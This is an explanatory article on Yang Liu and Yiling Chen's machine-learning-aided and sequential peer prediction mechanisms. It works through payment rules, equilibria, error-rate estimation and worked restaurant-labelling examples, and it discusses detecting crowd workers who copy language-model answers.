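# Yang Liu and Yiling Chen on Machine-Learning-Aided and Sequential Peer Prediction

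## Paying for answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people for answers that nobody can check against the truth, a problem also called "information elicitation without verification". The requester, who pays for the answers, sets each worker's payment by comparing their answer with other workers' answers. The aim is a payment rule under which workers earn the most by looking carefully at the task and honestly reporting what they saw.

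A typical requester is collecting data to train a machine-learning classifier, such as one that predicts whether a restaurant suits a Valentine's Day dinner. She might hire workers online to label a few thousand restaurants yes or no, which the papers write as +1 and −1. Some of these labels are matters of taste, and others would cost too much to verify. A worker who guesses, or who answers "yes" every time, submits labels that look much like anyone else's.

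Yang Liu and Yiling Chen published two theoretical papers on this problem in 2017. Liu was then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, hosted by Chen, according to IEEE.tv's *Yang Liu*. Chen had been a full professor of computer science there since 2015, according to Wikiwand's *Yiling Chen*. In *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, they set out to score each worker against the prediction of a classifier trained on the other workers' labels, rather than against another worker's answer. They wanted a scheme that handles dissimilar tasks, sends only a few of them to a second worker, and needs no advance knowledge of how often workers err. *Sequential Peer Prediction* considers a requester who knows neither how accurate her workers are nor what effort costs them. Its scheme runs over many rounds and learns what bonus to offer from the answers alone.

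### Pay for agreement

The simplest rule is to give two workers the same task and pay each of them one dollar if their answers match. This fails for a worker whose observation is in the minority. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the preprint of the 2005 article that gave peer prediction its name, shows why with an example about product ratings. The numbers in the example also apply to restaurants.

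Suppose half of all restaurants suit the occasion, so the class shares, which Liu and Chen write as P+ and P−, are both 0.5. Workers judge generously, seeing +1 at 85% of the suitable restaurants and 45% of the unsuitable ones. Their error rates are therefore p+ = 0.15 (the chance of seeing −1 when the truth is +1) and p− = 0.45 (the chance of seeing +1 when the truth is −1).

Suppose there are 200 restaurants, 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable. A worker sees −1 at 15 of the suitable ones and 55 of the unsuitable ones, so a worker who sees −1 can be fairly confident, at 55 to 15, that the restaurant is unsuitable. But the worker earns the dollar only if the other worker's report matches. At those 70 restaurants, a second honest worker would see +1 on average 0.85 × 15 + 0.45 × 55 = 37.5 times, or 54% of the time. The false report of +1 therefore earns 54 cents on average and the honest −1 earns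 46 cents, even though the worker believes the restaurant is unsuitable.

In game theory terms, the goal is a truthful equilibrium, in which each worker does best by reporting honestly, given that all the others do. Pay for agreement has no such equilibrium in the restaurant case. Instead, it has an equilibrium in uninformative strategies, which ignore what the worker observed. If everyone always says +1, every pair matches, everyone collects the full dollar without looking at a single restaurant, and nobody gains by doing anything else. Workers can also use flipped reporting, in which they all look at the task and report the opposite of what they saw. Flipped answers still contain all the information, but a requester who takes them at face value draws the wrong conclusions.

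### What earlier schemes had to know or ask

Miller and colleagues fixed the minority problem by no longer paying workers simply for matching. The requester uses a worker's report to compute how likely the next worker is to say +1, then scores that forecast against the next worker's actual report. She uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true probabilities. Under one such rule, the payment is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next worker's report.

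The worker who saw −1 now expects a higher score from reporting it honestly. An honest −1 produces the forecast "54% for +1", which matches the worker's belief, and the expected score is −0.69. A false +1 produces the forecast "71% for +1", which the worker thinks is too high, and the expected score is −0.75. The scores are negative, but the requester can add a constant to all of them, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing which report is best. The worker doesn't need to calculate anything, but does have to trust the requester's arithmetic.

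The drawback is that to get from a report to "54%" or "71%", the requester must know the class shares and the error rates, and with them the joint distribution of the workers' answers. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating these from past ratings, which a long-running review site may have but someone starting a new labelling job does not.

The rule also leaves uninformative equilibria in place. If everyone always says +1 in the restaurant case, each report produces the 71% forecast, which always comes true, and each worker scores about −0.34. A lone worker who switches to −1 would get about −0.62, so nobody switches. Honest workers average about −0.63, so workers earn more by all saying +1 than by telling the truth. The problem extends beyond logarithmic scoring. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a 2005 result by Jurca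 and Faltings for yes/no answers, one task and two workers. In that setting, any scheme that asks only for answers and has a truthful equilibrium also has an uninformative one that pays more. It is less clear whether real workers settle on such equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues call the evidence that these equilibria matter "compelling", but also cite a 2014 experiment in which they did not seem to be a problem.

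Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, does not require the requester to know the distribution. Each worker gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The payment rewards answers that turn out more common than the workers collectively predicted, and it also rewards accurate predictions. The workers must still know the distribution for the equilibrium to hold. The scheme also needs many workers on each question, and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, objected that a requester who pays by the label cannot afford them. A 2012 version by Witkowski and Parkes works with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that it pays workers the maximum possible reward if they all give the same constant answer.

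### The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment

For yes/no questions, Dasgupta and Ghosh avoided both demands by using the fact that a requester usually has many similar tasks. On one task, it is hard to tell two workers who looked carefully and agree from two who agree because they always say +1. With several tasks, the requester can tell them apart by comparing one worker's answer on one task with the other's answer on a different task, because workers who always say +1 agree just as often in that comparison.

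Let workers *i* and *j* share task *k*, and let $r_i(k)$ be worker *i*'s answer to it. Let $x_i$ be the fraction of +1 answers that worker *i* gave on some other tasks, and $x_j$ the same fraction for worker *j* on a separate set of tasks. The payment to worker *i* for task *k* is

$$\mathbf{1}[r_i(k)=r_j(k)] \;-\; \big[\,x_i x_j + (1-x_i)(1-x_j)\,\big]$$

where the first term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. The bracket is the rate at which the two would match if each tossed a coin with their own frequency of +1. The requester multiplies the result by a constant to turn it into money.

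Shnayder and colleagues give a small example. Worker 1 answers tasks A and B, and worker 2 answers B, C and D. Both say +1 on B, the task they share. Worker 1 says −1 on A, so $x_1 = 0$. Worker 2 says −1 on C and +1 on D, so $x_2 = 0.5$. The bracket is 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and each worker earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for task B. If both had said +1 on every task, the match on B would still count as 1, but the bracket would be 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and each worker would earn zero.

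The same deduction also gives the minority observer a reason to report honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh arrange the tasks so that each answer counts once towards a match and once, with equal weight, in the deduction for another task. The more common an answer is overall, the more it adds to the expected deductions. In the earlier example, the worker saw −1 at a restaurant, and workers say +1 at 65% of restaurants overall. An honest −1 matches the other worker 46% of the time and adds 0.35 to the expected deductions, a net gain of 0.11. A false +1 matches 54% of the time but adds 0.65, a net loss of 0.11.

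When both workers are honest, the average payment per task works out to

$$2\,P_+P_-\,(1-p_+-p_-)^2$$

which is 2 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.08 in the restaurant case. (Dasgupta and Ghosh print the special case with equal error rates, and drop the factor of 2, which affects none of their conclusions.) The payment shrinks towards zero as observations become uninformative, and also as nearly all tasks come to have the same true label. Then even careful workers agree little more than chance would have them agree, and the requester has to scale the payments up steeply to cover the cost of effort.

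Flipped reporting survives. If both workers reverse every answer, they match on exactly the same tasks as before. The fractions $x_i$ and $x_j$ turn into $1-x_i$ and $1-x_j$, which swaps the two products inside the bracket and leaves their sum alone. So the payment is the same on every single task, not just on average. Nothing in the formula depends on which answer has the name "+1". A worker who flips alone does badly, though, as the average payments in the restaurant case show:

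| What the two workers do | Pay for agreement | Dasgupta–Ghosh payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.625 | 0.08 |
| Both always say +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both flip | 0.625 | 0.08 |
| One reports honestly, one flips | 0.375 | −0.08 |

Researchers disagree about how much flipped reporting matters. Shnayder and colleagues think it is unlikely to be a problem in practice, since workers would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing over honesty. Liu and Chen count its removal among the main advantages of their classifier scheme, and write that almost all existing schemes have it as an equilibrium. The logarithmic rule in the restaurant case is an exception. The requester knows that +1 is the more common answer, so the two labels are not interchangeable, and a worker whose peers all flip does best by always saying −1.

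Shnayder and colleagues also extended the method to questions with more than two possible answers. For these questions, plain matching is safe only if seeing one answer makes every *other* answer less likely to come from the next worker. Essay grades break this condition. A grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 also thinks a colleague's 2 is more likely than usual, so two graders can raise their pay by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. In peer-assessment data from a large online-course provider, covering 104 questions and 325,523 assessments, the condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, pays for any pair of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. The requester has to know which pairs these are or estimate them from many tasks. No combination of strategies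 earns more than honesty under this mechanism, and uninformative strategies earn strictly less.

### What remained open

All of this depends on tasks being alike before anyone looks at them, and restaurants are not. Suppose some restaurants in the batch are candle-lit bistros, 95% of which suit the occasion, while workers still say +1 at 65% of the batch as a whole. A worker who sees −1 at a bistro thinks the next worker will say +1 with probability 0.79. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, an honest −1 then earns 0.21 − 0.35 = −0.14 on average, and a false +1 earns 0.79 − 0.65 = 0.14. The minority problem returns because the deduction is based on the whole batch and doesn't account for what the worker knows about bistros.

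Workers can also use visible differences between tasks to coordinate their answers. In an appendix to the full version of *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), Liu and Chen describe workers who agree to say −1 on odd-numbered tasks and +1 on even-numbered ones. They match on every shared task and the deduction is only a half, so each earns 0.5 per task without looking at any of them. The requester can shuffle the task numbers, but workers could still coordinate on something visible in the tasks themselves, such as candles. Liu and Chen knew of one earlier multi-task scheme, from 2016, designed for tasks that differ; the others assumed that tasks are alike.

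A second gap concerned workers' error rates, which the method of Miller and colleagues requires as an input. The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment works without them but requires giving every task to at least two workers, which spends money on repeat labels that could have bought new training examples. Liu and Chen wanted to estimate the error rates from the reports themselves, with only a small share of tasks assigned twice. Their method still assumes that the requester knows the class shares in advance.

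The third gap was the cost of effort. In every scheme here, the requester must choose a constant by which to multiply the payments, and the right constant depends on what it costs a worker to look properly. Workers guess if the constant is too small, and the requester overpays for every label if it is too large. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggested running trials with rising rewards to find it, but did not work out how. In a scheme that runs for many rounds, workers who expect to come back may withhold effort early on to push up later bonuses.

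Liu and Chen address these gaps with proofs. Neither paper reports an experiment, so there is no evidence in them on whether people paid this way would behave as the equilibria predict. Such evidence is scarce throughout this literature. In a review of similar methods, Lehmann (2024) called for more empirical work to validate them and observed that most are too complex to explain easily to participants.

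## Scoring a worker against a trained classifier

*Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction* takes the reference answer for each task from a classifier much like the one the requester wanted to build. The classifier takes the recorded features of a task, such as a restaurant's prices and lighting, and returns +1 or −1. After training on thousands of other workers' labels, it can predict the label of a restaurant that only one worker has seen.

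### How the mechanism works

Each worker labels one task. Suppose that the requester already knows the error rates p+ and p−, which in the full mechanism she estimates from the reports. She then pays a worker in three steps:

1. She trains a classifier on the labels of all the other workers, using a loss function that corrects for their errors.
2. She runs the classifier on this worker's task. The output is the reference answer.
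3. She scores the worker's label against the reference answer with a corrected loss, and pays more when the loss is lower.

The correction comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels*, a 2013 paper by Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari. Let $l(t,y)$ be the penalty for predicting $t$ when the label is $y$. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they do not. The surrogate loss is

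$$\varphi(t,y)=\frac{(1-p_{-y})\,l(t,y)\;-\;p_{y}\,l(t,-y)}{1-p_+-p_-}$$

where $y$ is now the worker's possibly wrong label, and $p_y$ is p+ when $y$ is +1 and p− when $y$ is −1. The payment is $-\varphi$, which the requester can rescale or shift by a constant. The formula requires p+ and p− to add up to less than 1, meaning that workers do better than chance.

With both error rates at 20%, a match has a surrogate loss of −1/3 and a mismatch 4/3. If a restaurant is suitable and the classifier predicts +1, an honest worker has an 80% chance of labelling it +1, so the average loss is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0. If the classifier predicts −1 instead, the average is 0.8 × 4/3 + 0.2 × (−1/3) = 1. The true label would have given the same losses. A classifier trained to minimise the surrogate loss on noisy labels therefore approaches the one that clean labels would have produced, although noisier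 labels slow this down. For the same reason, an honest worker's expected payment is the negative of the classifier's error rate.

The correction also treats the two labels differently when workers favor one of them. In the earlier restaurant case, workers were generous, with p+ = 0.15 and p− = 0.45. A matching +1 then pays 0.375 and a matching −1 pays 1.125, while a mismatched +1 costs 1.375 and a mismatched −1 costs 2.125. Under pay for agreement, a worker who saw −1 did better by falsely reporting +1, because a second worker was likely to be generous too. Against a classifier that is nearly always right, the honest −1 earns 0.43 on average and the false +1 loses 1.00.

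Liu and Chen give three conditions under which they say the classifier can play this role:

1. The requester knows a family of candidate classifiers with finite VC dimension. This is a measure of how flexible the family is, namely the largest number of tasks that its members can label in every possible way. If it is finite, a finite number of examples is enough to learn from.
2. The best classifier in the family is wrong on fewer than half of all tasks.
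3. That classifier is wrong on at most half of the tasks within each class.

The third condition excludes a classifier that always answers +1, since it would be wrong on every −1 task. Such a classifier can be the best available when nearly all tasks are +1 and their features are of little use in predicting the answer.

The classifier that scores a worker only has to be trained without that worker's own label. Training a separate classifier for every worker would be slow, so the requester can split the workers at random into two halves, train one classifier on each half, and score each worker with the classifier from the other half.

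Most tasks need only one worker, because the classifier's prediction replaces a second worker's label. The requester needs repeat labels only to estimate the error rates, so she needs none if she already knows those rates. Liu and Chen note that the number of repeats often needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

### A worked case, with and without effort

Suppose that 60% of restaurants are suitable (P+ = 0.6), both error rates are 20%, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of the tasks in each class. With 0-1 loss, a match pays +1/3 and a mismatch −4/3. If all the other workers are honest, one worker can expect the following:

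| What the worker does | Matches the classifier | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 77% | −0.05 |
| Always says +1 | 59% | −0.35 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | −0.50 |
| Always says −1 | 41% | −0.65 |
| Flips every answer | 23% | −0.95 |

Truthful reporting pays the most, which is consistent with Theorem 4.2 of the paper. Under that theorem, truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium when the three conditions hold, provided there are enough tasks for the estimates to be accurate.

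Theorem 8.1 extends this to workers who can choose whether to look at the task. Looking costs a worker *c*, and a worker who doesn't look sees the equivalent of a coin toss. The requester multiplies all payments by a factor large enough to make looking worthwhile. In the worked case, honest work earns 0.45 more than guessing before scaling, so if looking costs 9 cents, the factor would need to be just over 20 cents.

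In the proof, guessing is the only alternative to effort, and a worker who doesn't look earns the same amount however they report. This is true if the worker reports the coin toss or its opposite, but a lazy worker can also report +1 every time and lose only 0.35. The gap between looking and always reporting +1 is then 0.30, so the factor has to exceed 30 cents. At 25 cents, a worker who looks loses 10.25 cents, including the cost of effort, while one who always reports +1 loses only 8.75 cents. The theorem still holds because it requires only that some suitable factor exist, but a requester who took the factor from the proof would set it too low.

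### When one label is much more common

A larger problem arises when most tasks have the same true label. If 90% of the restaurants are suitable and everything else is unchanged, an honest worker still matches the classifier 77% of the time and earns −0.05. But the classifier now labels 86% of tasks +1, so a worker who always reports +1 earns +0.10. Honesty is no longer the best reply to honest colleagues, even though the three conditions hold and workers still do better than chance. With these error rates, this happens when P+ exceeds 0.8.

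The printed proof fails at inequality (10). The proof compares four strategies: honesty, flipping, always +1 and always −1. The expected losses from honesty and flipping have the same sum as those from the two constant answers. So if flipping is worse than both constant answers, which is inequality (10), honesty must be better than both. The inequality holds when P+ is 0.6, where the expected loss is 0.05 for honesty, 0.95 for flipping, and 0.35 and 0.65 for the constant answers. When P+ is 0.9, the constant answers have losses of −0.10 and 1.10, so always saying −1 is worse than flipping and always saying +1 is better than honesty.

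This calculation is based on the conference text, which only sketches the proof and refers to a full version for some details. The theorem stated there has no condition on the class shares that would exclude this case. The result also does not depend on using 0-1 loss. The classifier returns only +1 or −1, so any loss based on whether it agrees with the label takes just two values, and the strategies keep the same order.

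The cause is again the minority problem. Liu and Chen assume that observing a label raises the worker's belief in it, and they show in Lemma 2.1 that this is equivalent to p+ + p− < 1. But the worker can still believe that the other label is more likely. When 10% of restaurants are unsuitable, a worker who sees −1 should raise the probability of "unsuitable" from 10% to 31%. The restaurant is still more likely to be suitable, and the classifier is still more likely to predict +1.

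The paper also offers a simpler rule that pays a fixed amount whenever the worker matches the classifier. Theorem 7.1 states that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule too. That claim fails in the same way in the skewed case, where honesty earns the payment 77% of the time and always saying +1 earns it 86%. Skewed classes are common. One of the paper's examples is labelling websites that contain adult content, and in many collections few websites would contain any.

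A later draft contains a remedy. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, describe a "1/Prior" rule, which pays for a correct answer in inverse proportion to how common that answer is:

$$S(r,y)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[r=y]}{P_r}$$

Here $r$ is the report, $y$ is the true label and $P_r$ is the share of tasks whose true label is $r$. When P+ is 0.9, a correct +1 pays 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and a correct −1 pays 1/0.1 = 10. The worker who saw −1 expects 0.31 × 10 ≈ 3.08 from reporting −1 and 0.69 × 1.11 ≈ 0.77 from falsely reporting +1. The rule rewards an answer whose probability has risen above its base rate, and Lemma 2.1 guarantees this rise for an honest answer. The rule needs no new information because the requester already knows the class shares.

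The draft defines the rule against the true label and then corrects for errors in the reference answer, using the same formula as the surrogate loss. It leaves machine-learned reference answers to future work. In the skewed case the rule works even against the classifier's uncorrected predictions, though with a smaller margin over always saying −1:

| Average payment when P+ = 0.9 | Surrogate loss | Pay for matching the classifier | 1/Prior, true label | 1/Prior, classifier |
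|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.05 | 0.77 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Always +1 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Always −1 | −1.10 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Flipped | −0.95 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

### Copying the classifier

All these comparisons assume that a worker's report depends only on the label they observed, but real workers also see the task. If the classifier has learned that candle-lit restaurants are suitable, a worker who suspects this can answer based on the candles alone. A worker who always guesses the classifier's output correctly earns the full +1/3 on every task, compared with −0.05 for honesty. In the worked case, guessing it correctly more than 77% of the time beats honesty. The requester learns nothing from such labels that she could not get from the classifier.

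The 1/Prior rule doesn't prevent this. In the skewed case, a perfect copier earns 2.36 and an honest worker 1.61. Like the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, the rule also fails at the bistros, even though the mechanism's main attraction is that it can handle dissimilar tasks. If 60% of all restaurants are suitable but 95% of the bistros are, a worker who sees −1 at a bistro still gives it a 0.83 probability of being suitable. Scored against the true label, the honest −1 earns 0.43 on average and a false +1 earns 1.38, because the rule divides by each label's share of the whole batch.

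Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) later made the missing assumption explicit in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*. They assume that workers' observations are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. They explain that this rules out "side information" that workers could use to coordinate, and that no mechanism can guarantee truthful answers if workers have such information and the requester cannot access the truth.

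Language models have made side information easy to get. A worker can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer, and other workers who do the same will tend to agree. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who use crowdsourcing, concludes that it can survive only if researchers stop treating it as a quick way to collect or validate data. A third of the respondents (40 people) thought that some studies do not need purely human answers.

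*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which Liu co-wrote, addresses the detection of copied answers to multiple-choice questions, where there is no prose style to analyse. The requester puts the questions to a language model, sorts them by the model's answer, and applies the Correlated Agreement mechanism within each group. If two workers both copy the model exactly, they give the same answer throughout the group, so the reward for matching and the deduction cancel. Workers earn a reward only for agreement beyond what the model's answers explain, whereas the 2017 mechanism pays them to match the classifier.

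The same idea would work on the restaurants if the requester sorted them by the classifier's prediction and used the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment within each group. In the case with P+ = 0.6, copiers would earn nothing. But two honest workers would earn 0.034 per task, down from 0.173 without the sorting, because an accurate classifier leaves little for them to add. The requester would also again have to assign tasks twice.

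Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two sets of human labels. In one, workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people had made 10,461 comparisons between pairs of answers written by language models. Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters submitted a language model's answers, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time.

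The researchers measured how often a real worker scored higher than a simulated cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When the cheaters used GPT-4, the new method averaged 0.85 on the comparisons, while ordinary Correlated Agreement averaged 0.70. On the three comment-labelling tasks, the gain was only 0.01 or 0.02. The advantage was larger in bad conditions. Across random mixes of cheaters, the 10th-percentile score on the comparisons was 0.77 for the new method and 0.43 for the ordinary one. Older statistical methods also did well when there were few copiers or each used a different model.

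The method is guaranteed to deter every form of cheating only if the requester's own model answers account for nearly all the correlation among the copied ones. In the experiments they generally did not, even when both sets of answers came from the same model. When the requester used the same model as the cheaters, the experiments generally met a weaker condition, that two humans agree with each other more, after accounting for the model's answers, than copiers agree with humans or with one another. This is enough to deter workers who simply copy some of their answers, but not workers who form a judgement and then blend it with the model's.

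GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models tested. Workers in 2026 can use far stronger ones, so it is uncertain whether human answers still stand out in this way. Zhang and colleagues intended the method for questions where human judgement is the standard, and warned that it could reward the wrong correlations if models became much better than people at the task.

### Other ways to combine learning and payment

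Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) proposed the earlier scheme for dissimilar tasks in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*. They wanted to collect information about places in a city, where the usual answers vary with the place and the question, so they extended the Correlated Agreement mechanism to let each task have its own distribution of answers. Their scheme still scores each worker against another worker, so it needs more repeat labels than scoring against a classifier does.

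Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, use machine learning to find the payment rule itself, a function that scores a pair of workers' answers. The ideal function depends on the ratio of how often the two answers occur together on one task to how often they occur together on two separate tasks. The requester can estimate this ratio with a model that predicts one worker's answer from another's, by dividing the predicted probability of the answer by how common it is overall. As with the 1/Prior rule, a common answer earns little just for being common. Honesty earns more than other strategies, up to a small error, as long as the learned function is close enough to the ideal one. However, the mechanism assumes that tasks are alike before anyone looks at them.

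Liu also took the idea in the opposite direction, from paying workers to training classifiers. In *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), he and Hongyi Guo treat the classifier as if it were a worker and the noisy labels as its peers' reports. The best possible classifier corresponds to an honest worker, and a worse one to a worker who misreports. For a task $i$ and two other tasks $j$ and $k$ drawn at random, the basic form of their loss is

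$$l\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\;-\;l\big(f(x_j),\tilde y_k\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction from a task's features and $\tilde y$ is a noisy label. As in the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, the second term removes the agreement that would arise by chance. With 0-1 loss, a classifier that always says +1 has an average loss of zero, however common +1 is. Errors in the labels shrink the differences between classifiers by the factor 1 − p+ − p− but do not change which one is best, so training no longer requires the error rates that the surrogate loss takes as inputs. When the two classes are unequal, the basic form favours the classifier with the lowest sum of error rates in the two classes, which may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes overall.

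## Estimating error rates and detecting coordinated false reports

The 2017 payment rule requires the workers' error rates, which peer loss does not. The requester has no true labels to check answers against, so Liu and Chen estimate the error rates p+ and p− from how often workers agree with one another. They also use these estimates to detect when workers all ignore the task or all reverse their answers.

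### Two counts and two equations

The requester picks some tasks at random and sends each of them to a second worker. She then counts two things: the matching rate *q*, which is how often the two workers on a repeated task give the same label, and the share *m* of tasks with the label −1. When she scores a worker, she leaves that worker's own reports out of both counts. Mechanism 2 in the paper solves these equations for p+ and p−:

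$$P_+\big[p_+^2+(1-p_+)^2\big]+P_-\big[p_-^2+(1-p_-)^2\big]=q$$

$$P_+\,p_+ + P_-\,(1-p_-)=m$$

The first equation holds because two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong. The second equation adds the two sources of −1 labels, which are mistakes on +1 tasks and correct answers on −1 tasks.

In the earlier example, 60% of restaurants are suitable and both error rates are 20%. Honest workers then agree on 68% of repeated tasks and give the label −1 to 44% of restaurants. With 500 repeated tasks, the requester's measured matching rate would typically be off by about 2 percentage points. That error would shift her estimate of p+ by about 1.5 points and her estimate of p− by about 2.

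The method has three requirements:

- The requester knows the class shares P+ and P−, and they are not equal.
- All workers have the same error rates and follow the same reporting strategy.
- Workers' observations are independent of one another once the true label is fixed.

Liu and Chen acknowledge that the equations may have no solution, or a meaningless one, if workers follow different strategies. Differences in accuracy do less harm, because the equations still give the pool's average error rates if the requester draws the workers for each repeated task at random from a large pool.

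The requester generally needs the second labels. In *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove that a learner who has one noisy label per task and does not know the error rates can determine the best possible classifier only when there are exactly two classes of equal size. This is true even if the learner knows the share of tasks in each class.

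In the worked case, for example, a 44% share of −1 labels fits workers who err on 20% of both suitable and unsuitable restaurants, but it also fits workers who err on 6.7% of suitable restaurants and never on unsuitable ones. Suppose that workers give the label +1 to 48% of the restaurants of some kind. Under the first pair of error rates, such a restaurant has a 47% chance of being suitable, so the best classifier predicts −1. Under the second pair, the chance is 51%, so the best classifier predicts +1. Collecting a second label for each restaurant, which the theorem does not cover, would distinguish the two pairs, because the two labels would match 68% of the time under the first and 92.5% under the second.

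### Workers who ignore the task

If every worker reports −1, all pairs match and the share of −1 labels is 100%, so the equations give p+ = 1 and p− = 0. These error rates sum to 1, as they do under any strategy that ignores the task, because the chance of reporting −1 is then the same for both classes. The surrogate loss divides by 1 − p+ − p−, which is zero in these cases, so the requester switches to a fallback rule, Mechanism 4.

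Under this rule, she raises each estimate slightly, to at most 1, and scores the worker against another worker's report instead of the classifier's prediction. When everyone else reports −1, the corrected loss is 1 for a worker who also reports −1 and 0 for one who reports +1. The rule penalises agreement, so a worker gains by deviating when all the others give the same report. This proves the first part of Theorem 6.1, that neither "always −1" nor "always +1" is an equilibrium.

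The second part extends the claim to workers who report +1 with some fixed probability regardless of what they see. It excludes a probability of one half, so workers who all toss a fair coin may still be in equilibrium.

Other mixtures also appear to remain equilibria under the printed rule. Suppose everyone reports +1 at random on 70% of tasks. The estimates are 0.3 and 0.7, and adding 0.1 to each gives 0.4 and 0.8. A worker who reports +1 then has a corrected loss of 2 if the other worker agrees and −3 if not, which averages 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. A worker who reports −1 has a loss of 4 or −1, which averages 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. Nobody gains by changing their answers, so the mixture is still an equilibrium. Adding different amounts to the two estimates would make the averages differ. The paper leaves its argument for mixtures to a full version.

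Estimated error rates will almost never add up to exactly 1, even when every worker is guessing. In their 2018 draft on surrogate scoring rules, Liu and Chen therefore treat the reports as uninformative whenever the sum is within a small tolerance of 1.

### Workers who flip every report

Flipped reporting is harder to detect because the equations are quadratic and can have two solutions. The quantity $D = 1-p_+-p_-$ measures how much better than chance the reports are. It is positive for honest workers and negative for workers who flip. The two counts determine only $D^2$, so the requester cannot tell the sign of $D$ from them.

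In the worked case, D is either 0.6 or −0.6. The first value gives error rates of (0.20, 0.20), with p+ listed first, and the second gives (0.68, 0.92). The second pair is possible because workers with error rates of (0.32, 0.08) would produce it if they flipped every report.

| | Honest workers with error rates (0.20, 0.20) | Flipping workers with error rates (0.32, 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rate | 68% | 68% |
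| Share of −1 reports | 44% | 44% |
| Correct solution | (0.20, 0.20) | (0.68, 0.92) |
| Solution that adds up to less than 1 | (0.20, 0.20), right | (0.20, 0.20), wrong |
| Solution that Mechanism 3 picks | (0.68, 0.92), wrong | (0.68, 0.92), right |

Both groups produce the same two figures, so no rule that uses only these figures and the class shares can classify both groups correctly. When +1 is the more common label, Mechanism 3, the paper's selection rule, picks the solution with the larger p−/p+. This ratio is 1 for the first solution and 1.35 for the second, so the rule misclassifies the honest workers as flippers. When +1 is more common and there are two solutions, the rule classifies honest workers correctly only if their p−/p+ is greater than P+/P−, which is 1.5 here.

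Liu and Chen state that the rule selects the correct solution for honest workers, but the honest workers in the table are a counterexample. For the proof, they refer to a full version of the paper, which they say is on arXiv and their websites. The page for *Yang Liu 0018* in the dblp bibliography, last updated in May 2025, lists arXiv versions of *Sequential Peer Prediction* and *Surrogate Scoring Rules* but none of this paper, though a copy may exist elsewhere.

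The mistake would lead the requester to reverse the honest labels and train a classifier that predicts the opposite of the truth. If that classifier is wrong on 95% of the tasks in each class, an honest worker earns −0.99 on average and a worker who flips earns −0.09, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. She could instead always pick the solution whose error rates add up to less than 1, which would be right for honest workers. But if workers with error rates of (0.20, 0.20) all flipped, she would take their reports as honest, and flipping would be an equilibrium with the same two average payments.

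Theorem 4.3, which says that flipped reporting is not an equilibrium, still holds because it assumes accurate estimates, but the estimation step does not guarantee them. With accurate estimates, the requester knows that the other workers are flipping and can still train a good classifier. A worker who sees +1 is then more confident that the classifier will predict +1 than a worker who sees −1 is. If reporting +1 is the better choice for a worker who saw −1, it is an even better choice for one who saw +1, so flipping both answers cannot be the best strategy. This argument also holds when one label is much more common than the other.

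Sometimes the second solution is impossible because it contains a probability above 1. When 60% of tasks are +1 and the two error rates are equal, this happens if the error rates are below about 14%. When both error rates are 20%, it happens if P+ exceeds two thirds. The requester can then discard the impossible solution, although Mechanism 3 does not include this step. In the worked case, honesty remains the best reply until P+ reaches 0.8, so the mechanism does work when P+ is between two thirds and 0.8.

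Task features offer another way to choose, which the paper does not use. If they predict suitability well, honest workers would give the label +1 to about 80% of the restaurants in the larger group and 20% in the smaller, while the flipping workers would give it to about 32% and 92%, respectively.

### Asking a third worker

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by sending each task to at least three workers. In the example, all three workers report +1 on 31.0% of tasks if they are honest and on 33.1% if they flip their answers.

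The third label helps because it brings in the cube of D, which is negative when D is negative. Let *a* be the share of +1 reports, *b* the rate at which two workers both say +1, and *c* the rate at which three do. The equations in the paper can be rearranged as

$$b-a^2=P_+P_-\,D^2$$

$$c-3ab+2a^3=P_+P_-(P_--P_+)\,D^3$$

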